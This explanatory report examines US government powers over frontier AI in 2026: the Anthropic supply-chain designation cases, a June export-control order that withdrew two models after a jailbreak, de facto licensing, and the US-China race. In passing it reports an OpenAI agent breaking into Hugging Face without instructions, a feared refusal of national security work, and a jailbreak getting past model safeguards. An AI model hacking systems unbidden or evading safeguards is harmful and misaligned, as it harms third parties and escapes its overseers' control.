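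Anthropic lost under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reported that this law defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would design one that refused necessary national security work.

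Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and thought it required deceptive and subversive acts, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority's reading does seem to let the Pentagon exclude almost any AI supplier that turns down a contract term the Pentagon considers essential, since every AI company shapes its models through training and the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

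The rulings interpret different statutes in compatible ways, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation. But they conflict on the government's motive. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

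Trump boasted on September 14 of having stopped Anthropic. Lin had ruled 18 days earlier that his administration had broken the law in its treatment of the company. The D.C. Circuit ruled 11 days after the boast, and it did not find that Anthropic had done anything bad either. The majority wrote that it had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions".

### The June order and the withdrawal of two models

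The June episode fits Trump's description better. It came ten days after he signed an order that was supposed to keep AI oversight voluntary.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, created the voluntary framework. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, then design a way for developers to ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws.

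Trump included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. On paper, a company could ignore the framework and release its model without the government's permission. The clause ruled out an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs before sale. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the test would be just what a compulsory system needed. A legal analysis on Just Security argued that Trump could not have required licenses anyway, because the order invoked no statute giving him that power, and predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to do so.

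At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which invoked an export-control statute to require a license for giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, but he found the legal basis for the June order more plausible than the one for the designation.

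The two sides agreed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Security researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, reportedly found the jailbreak about a day before the order. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

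David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too. It also said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Rasser said it was unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

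Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days, and both models were available again by July 1. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) noted that while access was cut off, the order had also hurt people who defend computer systems. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23 and told the court that losing access was making its business less viable.

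Some observers saw the order as revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Some evidence supports this, since Hegseth celebrated the order publicly and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later the administration also restricted a model from OpenAI, which had signed a Pentagon contract when Anthropic would not. Revenge is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although bad relations may well have made officials harsher or slower to listen.

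In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent the June letter, said that Anthropic was back on the right side. Trump brought the matter up again days later. Lutnick's phrase is an odd way to describe compliance with a safety requirement, because it refers to Anthropic's standing with the government rather than the safety of its model, and a company can't test its product against that standard.

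### GPT-5.6 and the "de facto" license

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but when it announced them on June 26, it at first released them only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said that the government had asked for the limit and that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Altman called this "bad news". OpenAI also said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

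Adam Conner argues that these events together created a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step did. He made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and returned to it in Lawfare that October. The government first asked companies to show it their models voluntarily. It then used export controls on Anthropic, which showed other companies that the same could happen to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a request it plainly disliked, and then waited for permission to launch. In Conner's view, a program is not really voluntary if companies have reason to expect punishment for refusing.

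The argument appeals to people who otherwise disagree with Conner. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank friendlier to the technology industry, but on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the program as an involuntary preapproval system in practice.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the summer of 2026 for the most capable models, though the evidence that OpenAI felt threatened is weak. OpenAI never said it did, and it may have thought that cooperating would get the model to the public faster. Two companies in one month are also a small sample. But OpenAI's lawyers are unlikely to have ignored what had just happened to Anthropic, and the public got GPT-5.6 only after officials agreed.

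This licensing was unusual, though. An ordinary license has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and some way to appeal. The administration had not published its framework, so Conner could do little more than list questions in his October article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). He didn't know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether companies in the program could still share models with foreign governments.

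Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. Conner imagined officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. He did not claim that anything like this had happened, but voters might never find out if the system were secret.

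### Six powers and one unsafe model

The easiest way to test Trump's claim is to take a hypothetical case and apply the laws most likely to cover it. An American company plans to release a new model on Friday. Outside evaluators have told the company that the model can break into well-defended computer systems and that its safeguards are easy to bypass. The company disagrees and intends to go ahead. The model will stay on the company's servers, and customers will use it over the internet. The company has no government contracts, and the model has not hurt anyone yet.

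| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Export control law | A foreign person could receive controlled technology, or officials connect an item with certain foreign military or intelligence uses | A license before the transfer, if necessary at once and by private letter |
| Procurement exclusion | Officials find that a supplier could subvert or manipulate a product the government relies on | Removal from government systems and from contractors' work on them |
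| Defense Production Act | The president needs goods, services or information for national defense | Priority for government orders, and answers to official questions |
| Emergency economic powers | The president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | A halt to transactions in which foreigners have an interest |
| Consumer protection law | A company deceives people, or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Changes to products and practices, usually through an order or a settlement |
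| Computer crime law | Someone intentionally gets into a computer without authorization, or intentionally damages one | Prison, fines and compensation for victims |

**Export control law** would probably stop the release by Friday. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without the usual public rulemaking. Willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the company would almost certainly comply before disputing the letter, as Anthropic did.

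Anthropic might have a good argument that giving foreigners access to its models is not an export. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses a model by typing questions never sees its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls clearly applied already.

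The department could reply that foreigners can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review doubted this argument would work, because the rules already deal with a similar case. Under the same provision, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

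Another weakness of the letter to Anthropic was that it cited a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted access for all foreigners.

Even a legal export control would protect Americans only from foreign users. If the company verified its customers' citizenship or residence, it could still release the model to Americans on Friday, and American criminals could use it. The government would also have to act before the company published the weights for anyone to download. After that, the developer loses control of them, and export controls can help only at certain chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

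**Procurement exclusions** would not affect the release. The Pentagon could keep the model out of its systems, and the evaluators' warning would be an excellent reason to do so. But the company has no government business to lose, and Lin found that the 2010 law did not let the Pentagon make contractors cut unrelated ties with a supplier. The power works best against companies that already do business with the government, so it gives the Pentagon some influence over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but very little over a start-up that sells chatbots to consumers.

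Trump could use the **Defense Production Act** to find out what was wrong by demanding the evaluators' findings, much as Biden used it to demand reports from developers. He could also put a government order for the model ahead of other customers' orders. But Congress wrote the act to get things made and delivered. It has no provision for declaring a product unsafe and keeping it off the market, and a president who tried to use it that way would risk a lawsuit. Willful violations carry a maximum of one year in prison and a $10,000 fine, a small sum for a frontier AI company.

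Hegseth's threat against Anthropic also shows that the act can work against safety. He wanted to use it to remove a company's restrictions, and in the imaginary case a president could demand a version of the model with fewer safeguards for military use. But the act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. This is close to the legal help Amodei said companies would need to slow down together, though the administration would have to want such an agreement.

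**Emergency economic powers** come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents mostly use for sanctions. The act requires a threat that comes largely from outside the country. Anthropic is an American company, so Trump would have to declare an emergency about foreign hackers who might use its model. He could then try to bar the company from serving foreigners, but the act has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. Legion has already argued that this exception covers the output of AI models.

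The Supreme Court also made it riskier for the government to interpret these powers broadly when it struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. According to Rasser, that decision relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to clearly authorize decisions of great economic and political importance. A ban on releasing a frontier model might well be such a decision. The doctrine could also limit export controls on AI, and Legion invoked it against the June letter.

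**Consumer protection law** depends heavily on what the company tells the public. If it advertised the model as secure while withholding a report that the model was insecure, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could accuse it of deception. If it published the report and released the model anyway, the commission would have to argue that the release was unfair, meaning likely to cause consumers substantial injury. That is harder to argue when the likely victims of the hacking are other companies and their customers, who never agreed to use the model. State attorneys general have similar laws, and California's suit against OpenAI relies on one.

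The FTC can impose serious restrictions once it wins a case or a company settles. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after the commission accused it of wrongly flagging customers as shoplifters. But that case came after years of alleged harm. The commission can ask a judge for a quick injunction, but it would have to show that a model nobody had used yet was likely to break the law. The commission has also become more lenient toward AI companies. In December 2025, following the AI Action Plan, it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

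**Computer crime law** is the most obvious source of the "CRIMINAL" power Trump wrote about, but it would not help on Friday, because releasing a model that can hack is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. If a customer later used the model to break into a bank, prosecutors could charge the customer, but they could charge the company only if they could tie it to the crime, for example by showing that it had knowingly helped.

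The law is less clear when an agent breaks in without instructions, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The act requires intentional access, and courts have not settled whose intention counts when a machine chooses the target. In the hypothetical case, the evaluators' warning would make it harder for the company to claim ignorance, but the company could know that its model might attack someone without intending it to.

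The company could also cancel the release and run the model only in its own tests, as OpenAI was doing with the research model behind most of the July attack. An export control could then keep foreign employees away from the model, and the Defense Production Act could force the company to answer questions about it. But none of the six powers clearly lets the government order a company to stop running such a model or to contain it better. That is a big gap, because developers increasingly use their most capable models internally to build the next ones.

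### Flexible powers or arbitrary ones

Broad powers have advantages when a technology changes this fast. Congress could spend years defining a dangerous model, only for the definition to be out of date before the law took effect. In June the administration got the models withdrawn roughly a day after hearing about a jailbreak, and it restored them in less than three weeks. Even Conner accepts, in the Center for American Progress article, that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A defender of Trump could add that companies cooperate because they don't know how far the government will go.

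Critics object mainly to that uncertainty. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of government interventions in particular companies, made without clear rules. If Anthropic was right that other public models had the same vulnerabilities, the government stopped one product and left its competitors alone. The public can't check whether Sacks was right because the government did not publish its evidence. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "baffling" because the administration was loosening export controls on advanced chips for China while cutting off close allies from Anthropic's models.

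Days before the June letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. But he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

Critics also say the government acts too late. It did with Fable 5, which already had a very large number of users when the letter arrived, but OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launching it. The voluntary framework can therefore solve the timing problem if companies take part and the government has enough people to examine what they submit. It is doubtful that the government has enough people. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, had completed more than 40 evaluations by July 2026, but it had only about 30 staff. It had received about $30 million since 2024, which Rasser put at roughly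 a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

Rasser complained that officials had no option between doing nothing and shutting a model off worldwide. He thought they should be able to require a patch and some monitoring for a narrow jailbreak. For a more serious weakness, they could limit who has access until the company fixes it. He wanted Congress to create an agency with these powers, along with deadlines, written findings and court review. Setting this up would take longer than sending a letter, but companies would know what to expect, and a judge could check whether the government had a case.

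Trump's claim holds up as a description of what his administration can do in practice, but it is much weaker as a description of what the law allows. The administration made a frontier model unavailable worldwide in one evening and delayed another with a request. However, a judge ruled that one of the two designations was illegal, and the other survived under a statute on government purchasing. Export control is the only one of the six powers that could probably stop an unsafe release in time, but it covers foreigners' access and may not cover the use of a hosted model.

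His claim that a president is the only guardrail AI needs is even weaker. In the imaginary case, the company has no legal duty to tell the government what the evaluators found. Someone would have to warn a senior official before Friday, as Jassy did about the jailbreak in June. The official would then have to take the warning seriously and be willing to use a power that a court might strike down.

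## The argument that limits on AI would help China

Trump thought that limits on American AI would give China the lead, so he did not ask Congress to fill the gaps in the government's existing powers. People can reject his hoax claim and still find this argument persuasive, and Amodei accepts much of it.

### Trump's argument spelled out

Trump said in Ireland that whoever wins AI wins, and the next day he wrote that only China was happy about the opposition to AI. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *特朗普竟污蔑：令人作呕的阴谋，只有中国会高兴* (2026), he also wrote that people worried about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and told them not to kill the goose that lays the golden eggs.

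Trump never set out the argument in full. It holds only if the AI race has a decisive winner, limits would slow American companies, China would not slow down, and the American lead is small enough to lose.

Trump contradicted the last of these. On September 26 he told reporters that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and would not put on the brakes, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). With a larger lead, American companies could spend more time on safety without losing it.

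### Does anyone win?

AI could matter enormously to national power without producing a winner. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In its four years as the only nuclear power, the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. AI spreads faster than nuclear weapons did, partly because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download.

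The best reason to think AI is different is recursive self-improvement. If a country's AI does most of the work of building the next generation, a small lead could grow, and the leader might gain hacking or military abilities that its rival can't counter. Shortages of chips and electricity could also slow the leader down, and nobody knows which will happen.

Trump can't easily use this argument, because recursive self-improvement is also one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow down. An AI powerful enough to settle the rivalry between two superpowers would be very dangerous if its developers lost control of it. Trump called the fear of losing control a hoax.

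He may have meant only an economic race for customers, investment and technical standards. That would remove the contradiction, but it would also make a delay less serious, because a company that launches a model a few months late can try to win back the sales it lost.

Altman answers the China argument by saying that competition does not justify recklessness. If AI can escape control, a country gains very little by being the first to build an unsafe system. But this leaves open how cautious the United States can be without falling behind China, and a Trump supporter could agree with Altman while denying that American companies are being reckless.

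### How far ahead the United States is

In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*. Using an index that combines scores from many tests of AI models, Epoch found that the gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch could include only models that outsiders can test. Companies also have unreleased models, such as the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, so the true gap may be larger or smaller.

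A seven-month lead means more when progress is fast, even if it does not sound like "a lot". If an ability doubles every year, a model seven months ahead has about 1.5 times as much of it. If the ability doubles every four months, that model has about 3.4 times as much.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's large AI computing clusters and China about 15%, although its data covered only 10 to 20% of the global total. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

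Chinese companies may also be keeping up partly by copying. In early September 2026, US agencies accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models "at an industrial scale". Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

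If the accusation is true, it supports both sides of the argument. A rival that can copy a model within months can erase a lead, as Trump fears. But a company that depends on copying American models would also slow down if American companies did. American companies could also protect their lead by making their models harder to distill, without building new ones any faster.

### Would limits slow American companies?

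How much a limit would slow AI companies depends on the kind of limit. A cap on the speed of AI progress is meant to slow them down. Embedded evaluators might delay a release when they find a problem, but they can do most of their work while a company continues its own. A requirement to publish a safety framework takes staff time but very little computing power.

California's act on frontier models had been in force for almost nine months when Trump said that the United States was leading by a lot. This shows that a country can regulate the safety of frontier models and stay ahead, although the lead might have been bigger without the act. Trump's argument is therefore much stronger against Amodei's speed limits than against the disclosure and testing that Amodei also wanted.

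### What Xi had actually said

Stan noted that Trump did not say where Xi had supposedly "just announced" a hands-off policy on AI. Trump was probably referring to the summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies in New Delhi on September 12 and 13, where Xi talked about AI the day before Trump's post.

Xi's speech on September 13 contains no such announcement. He called for faster work on "a consensus-based global AI governance framework" and said that countries should develop AI "for the positive and for good". He also offered to set up an open-source AI community for BRICS countries, cooperate on large language models and hold training courses (Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026)). In July, he had also said that developing and governing AI should be a global effort (ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026))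 and promised to help developing countries build their own capacity (China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026)).

*AI cooperation helps narrow tech divisions* (Yang, 2026) reports that Xi also proposed a BRICS initiative on "AI-empowered new industrialization" in New Delhi. Trump or his staff may have heard about this proposal and taken it to mean that China would put no obstacles in front of AI. That interpretation would loosely reflect Xi's enthusiasm for the technology but omit his request for rules.

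Chinese authorities had just released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it updates China's categories of AI risk and recommends technical and administrative responses. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the authorities had released it "yesterday". 凤凰网 carried his remarks on the morning of September 16, so he probably spoke at the previous afternoon's briefing. If so, the framework came out on September 14 in Beijing, hours before Trump posted his claim.

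### China's rules and China's speed

China also has binding rules. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Their models must uphold "core socialist values". Under official guidance from 2024, developers should test each model on questions it ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks.

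A Chinese developer needs official clearance before it launches a chatbot, while Trump's June order explicitly imposed no such requirement on American developers. China's rules could partly explain its lag, but the shortage of chips is a more obvious cause.

Most of the rules govern what models tell the public, and much of this is political censorship. They do little to address the danger Amodei described. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese company could run a swarm of agents in its own laboratory without registering them under those rules. None of the rules limits how fast a company may improve its models.

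Beijing also wants AI adopted widely and quickly. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. Trump is wrong that China doesn't restrict AI, but he is probably right that it wouldn't slow down on its own. It is much harder to tell whether China would slow down in return for an American slowdown, because no American government has made that offer.

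### Was China happy?

Guo was answering remarks by people in the American AI industry and did not mention Trump. He said that the faster AI advances, the more quickly people must improve measures to prevent a loss of control. Guo, a Chinese official, was publicly endorsing a fear that Trump had just called a hoax. He also said that a few countries or companies could hardly find a workable solution alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel. This implicitly criticized Amodei's plan to begin with companies in democracies.

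Reactions varied. The Chinese article that carried Guo's remarks accused Trump of slander in its headline. Watching America's *China Has Slammed the US for ‘Fearmongering’ around AI* (2026) reported that China had also accused the United States of stirring up fear, although Beijing had worries of its own. *When China laughs at the US’ AI boom* (Yew, 2026) reported that by November, Chinese social media users were making fun of Trump's AI push with fake AP reports and Mao-style posters.

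Trump has some evidence of Chinese interest in opposition to data centers. In June, OpenAI reported that Chinese-speaking users had asked ChatGPT for slogans and cartoons against Trump's trade and technology policies. South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026) describes them as propagandists. These users evidently thought the subject was worth exploiting, but this doesn't show that they created the opposition or had much effect on it. They also have no evident connection to Amodei, Coxon or anyone else who warned about frontier models that September.

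China could still benefit from a slowdown, whatever its officials say. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that restrain the leader. Xi gives up almost nothing by making speeches about global governance, so they are weak evidence of what he wants, much like an AI company's general call for regulation.

### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei argues that the United States can slow down because it is ahead. In his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". Under his proposal, American companies would use part of the lead for safety work, while export controls would keep advanced chips out of China and extend the lead. Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with China that each side could verify.

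Simple arithmetic shows how little room this leaves. Suppose the United States is $L$ months ahead and slows to a fraction $s$ of its normal speed, while China carries on at that normal speed. The lead shrinks by $1-s$ months every month, so China catches up after

$$T=\frac{L}{1-s}$$

months. By then American AI is $T(1-s)=L$ months behind where it would have been. With a seven-month lead and half speed, China catches up after 14 months, and safety researchers have gained seven months. At three-quarters speed, China needs 28 months to catch up, but the researchers have still gained only seven. A gentler slowdown takes longer to use up the lead without buying any more time in total.

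Amodei hoped for an extra year or two for researchers. A seven-month lead can't provide that unless the United States is willing to fall behind or China also slows down. His plan therefore depends on the chip controls and the international agreement. If a chip shortage held China to three-quarters speed too, both countries could continue at that pace for four years, and researchers would gain a full year while the United States kept its lead.

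The calculation treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, they would slow down somewhat when American companies did, and the United States could gain more than seven months. But a cautious president would not want to use up the whole lead, so the usable part is smaller than $L$.

### Selling chips to the rival

Chip sales are the hardest part of Trump's record to reconcile with his warnings about China. In April 2025, his administration restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the restriction that summer in exchange for 15% of the revenue. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. The following month, a Commerce Department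 rule required case-by-case review and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

The Justice Department announced on the same December day that it had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. The smugglers had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and the H200 was one of the chips Trump agreed to sell that day. The federal prosecutor in the case said the country that controlled these chips would control AI.

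Supporters of the sales, including Huang and Sacks, make a serious argument that if Chinese developers build on Nvidia's chips and software, they remain dependent on an American company, and Huawei earns less money to develop alternatives. Beijing seems to share some of this reasoning, since Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips in 2025. But dependence on Nvidia would take years to benefit the United States, while a Chinese company can train a better model as soon as the chips arrive.

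Amodei strongly opposes the chip sales. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overblown, because chips are not weapons and have many harmless uses, but his position is at least consistent. If whoever wins AI wins everything, it makes little sense to sell a rival the chips it most lacks. Chip sales and a slowdown can both shrink the American lead, but only a slowdown gives safety researchers more time.

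Smuggling weakens the controls that remain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. Smugglers typically buy through companies in other countries and hide who will use the chips.

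Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. When he testified to the Senate on December 3, 2026, he said he now believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, and lawmakers signaled they would continue to investigate, Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

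Huang's admission is more credible because he had strong commercial reasons to play down smuggling. It doesn't establish how many chips reached China. If the number is large, China has more computing power than official sales suggest, and there is less time for Amodei's plan to work.

### Catching a cheat

China could also sign an agreement and break it. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years. But the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's bases, and both countries destroyed their missiles of that type.

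Missiles are easier to count than training runs, but training a frontier model takes a great many chips, and inspectors could count those. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a system with three parts:

- Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which an inspector could retrieve later.
- The developer would keep records that let inspectors confirm which training run had produced the snapshot.
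- Governments would track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

Inspectors could rely on a random sample of chips. If a country declared 100,000 chips and secretly used 1,000 of them for a forbidden training run, inspectors who checked 500 at random would have only about a 0.7% chance ($0.99^{500}$) of missing all 1,000. But if the country left those 1,000 chips off its list, inspectors would not find them even by checking every declared chip.

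Smuggling is a problem for an agreement as well as for export controls, because inspectors could not find the chips that have already disappeared into China through front companies. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a cheat needs to hide fewer chips over time. Inspectors would also have to look inside some of the most secret facilities in both countries, which neither military would like.

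Trump's supporters could add that cheating would be easier for China. Coxon could resign from an American company and say publicly what frightened him, and a journalist or a court could follow it up. A Chinese researcher who did the same would take a much greater risk. The United States would therefore have to rely on its intelligence agencies or conduct more intrusive inspections in China than China would need in America.

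Still, a country that cheated would have trouble hiding a very large project, because the biggest data centers use as much electricity as a city and their construction is visible from satellites. Verification could probably catch a secret attempt to race far ahead, but it would be much worse at catching small violations. An agreement might therefore be workable if it could survive one side gaining a few months by cheating, but it would be a bad one to sign if it couldn't.

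### US–China talks in autumn 2026

Within a week of Trump's posts, US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations before Xi's visit to Washington, and the Chinese side called the exchange candid and constructive, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xi then spent three days at a summit with Trump. American lawmakers and experts had hoped for a breakthrough on AI, but Trump said, "we didn't spend that much time talking about it". He also rejected closer cooperation on the technology, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

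The summit produced two modest agreements on AI. The governments would hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with a session in November, and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version still used "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

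On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in New York about the next meeting between Trump and Xi, to be held at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and the alert channel to cover serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted people to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. As *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out, the arrangement did not commit either government to slow down.

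Bessent's plan is hard to reconcile with the claim that the danger is a hoax, because an emergency channel is only useful if serious incidents can happen. But it fits Trump's argument about the race fairly well, since both countries can warn each other about accidents and share testing methods while building as fast as they like. A limit on speed would be much harder to agree on, because Trump did not want one and Xi had not proposed one.

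A channel could still lead to further agreements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972. But nine years is a long time in AI, and the details of the new channel were still unclear in mid-November. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

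Those details would matter a lot if American agents broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. An official in Washington would have to admit that an American company had lost control of its agents, probably before anyone knew how far the agents had got. An official in Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe that nobody had sent them.

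## Data centers, public opinion and Google's investment in Finland

Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against "AI and Data Centers", implying that the same people opposed both for the same reasons. But Americans who object to a data center near their home mostly talk about bills, water and land, and many do not expect AI to wipe anyone out. Trump also suggested that obstacles at home were driving investment abroad, citing Google's plan to build in Finland. Google had given quite different reasons for the plan.

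### What the neighbors object to

In an I&I/TIPP poll that Issues & Insights (2026) published in August, 37% of respondents said higher electricity costs would concern them most about a large data center near their community. Demand on the grid came second (21%), followed by noise and environmental effects (14%) and water use (13%). These are all local effects, so the answers don't show how many people also object to AI itself. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* linked the opposition to similar complaints about resources, pollution and energy bills.

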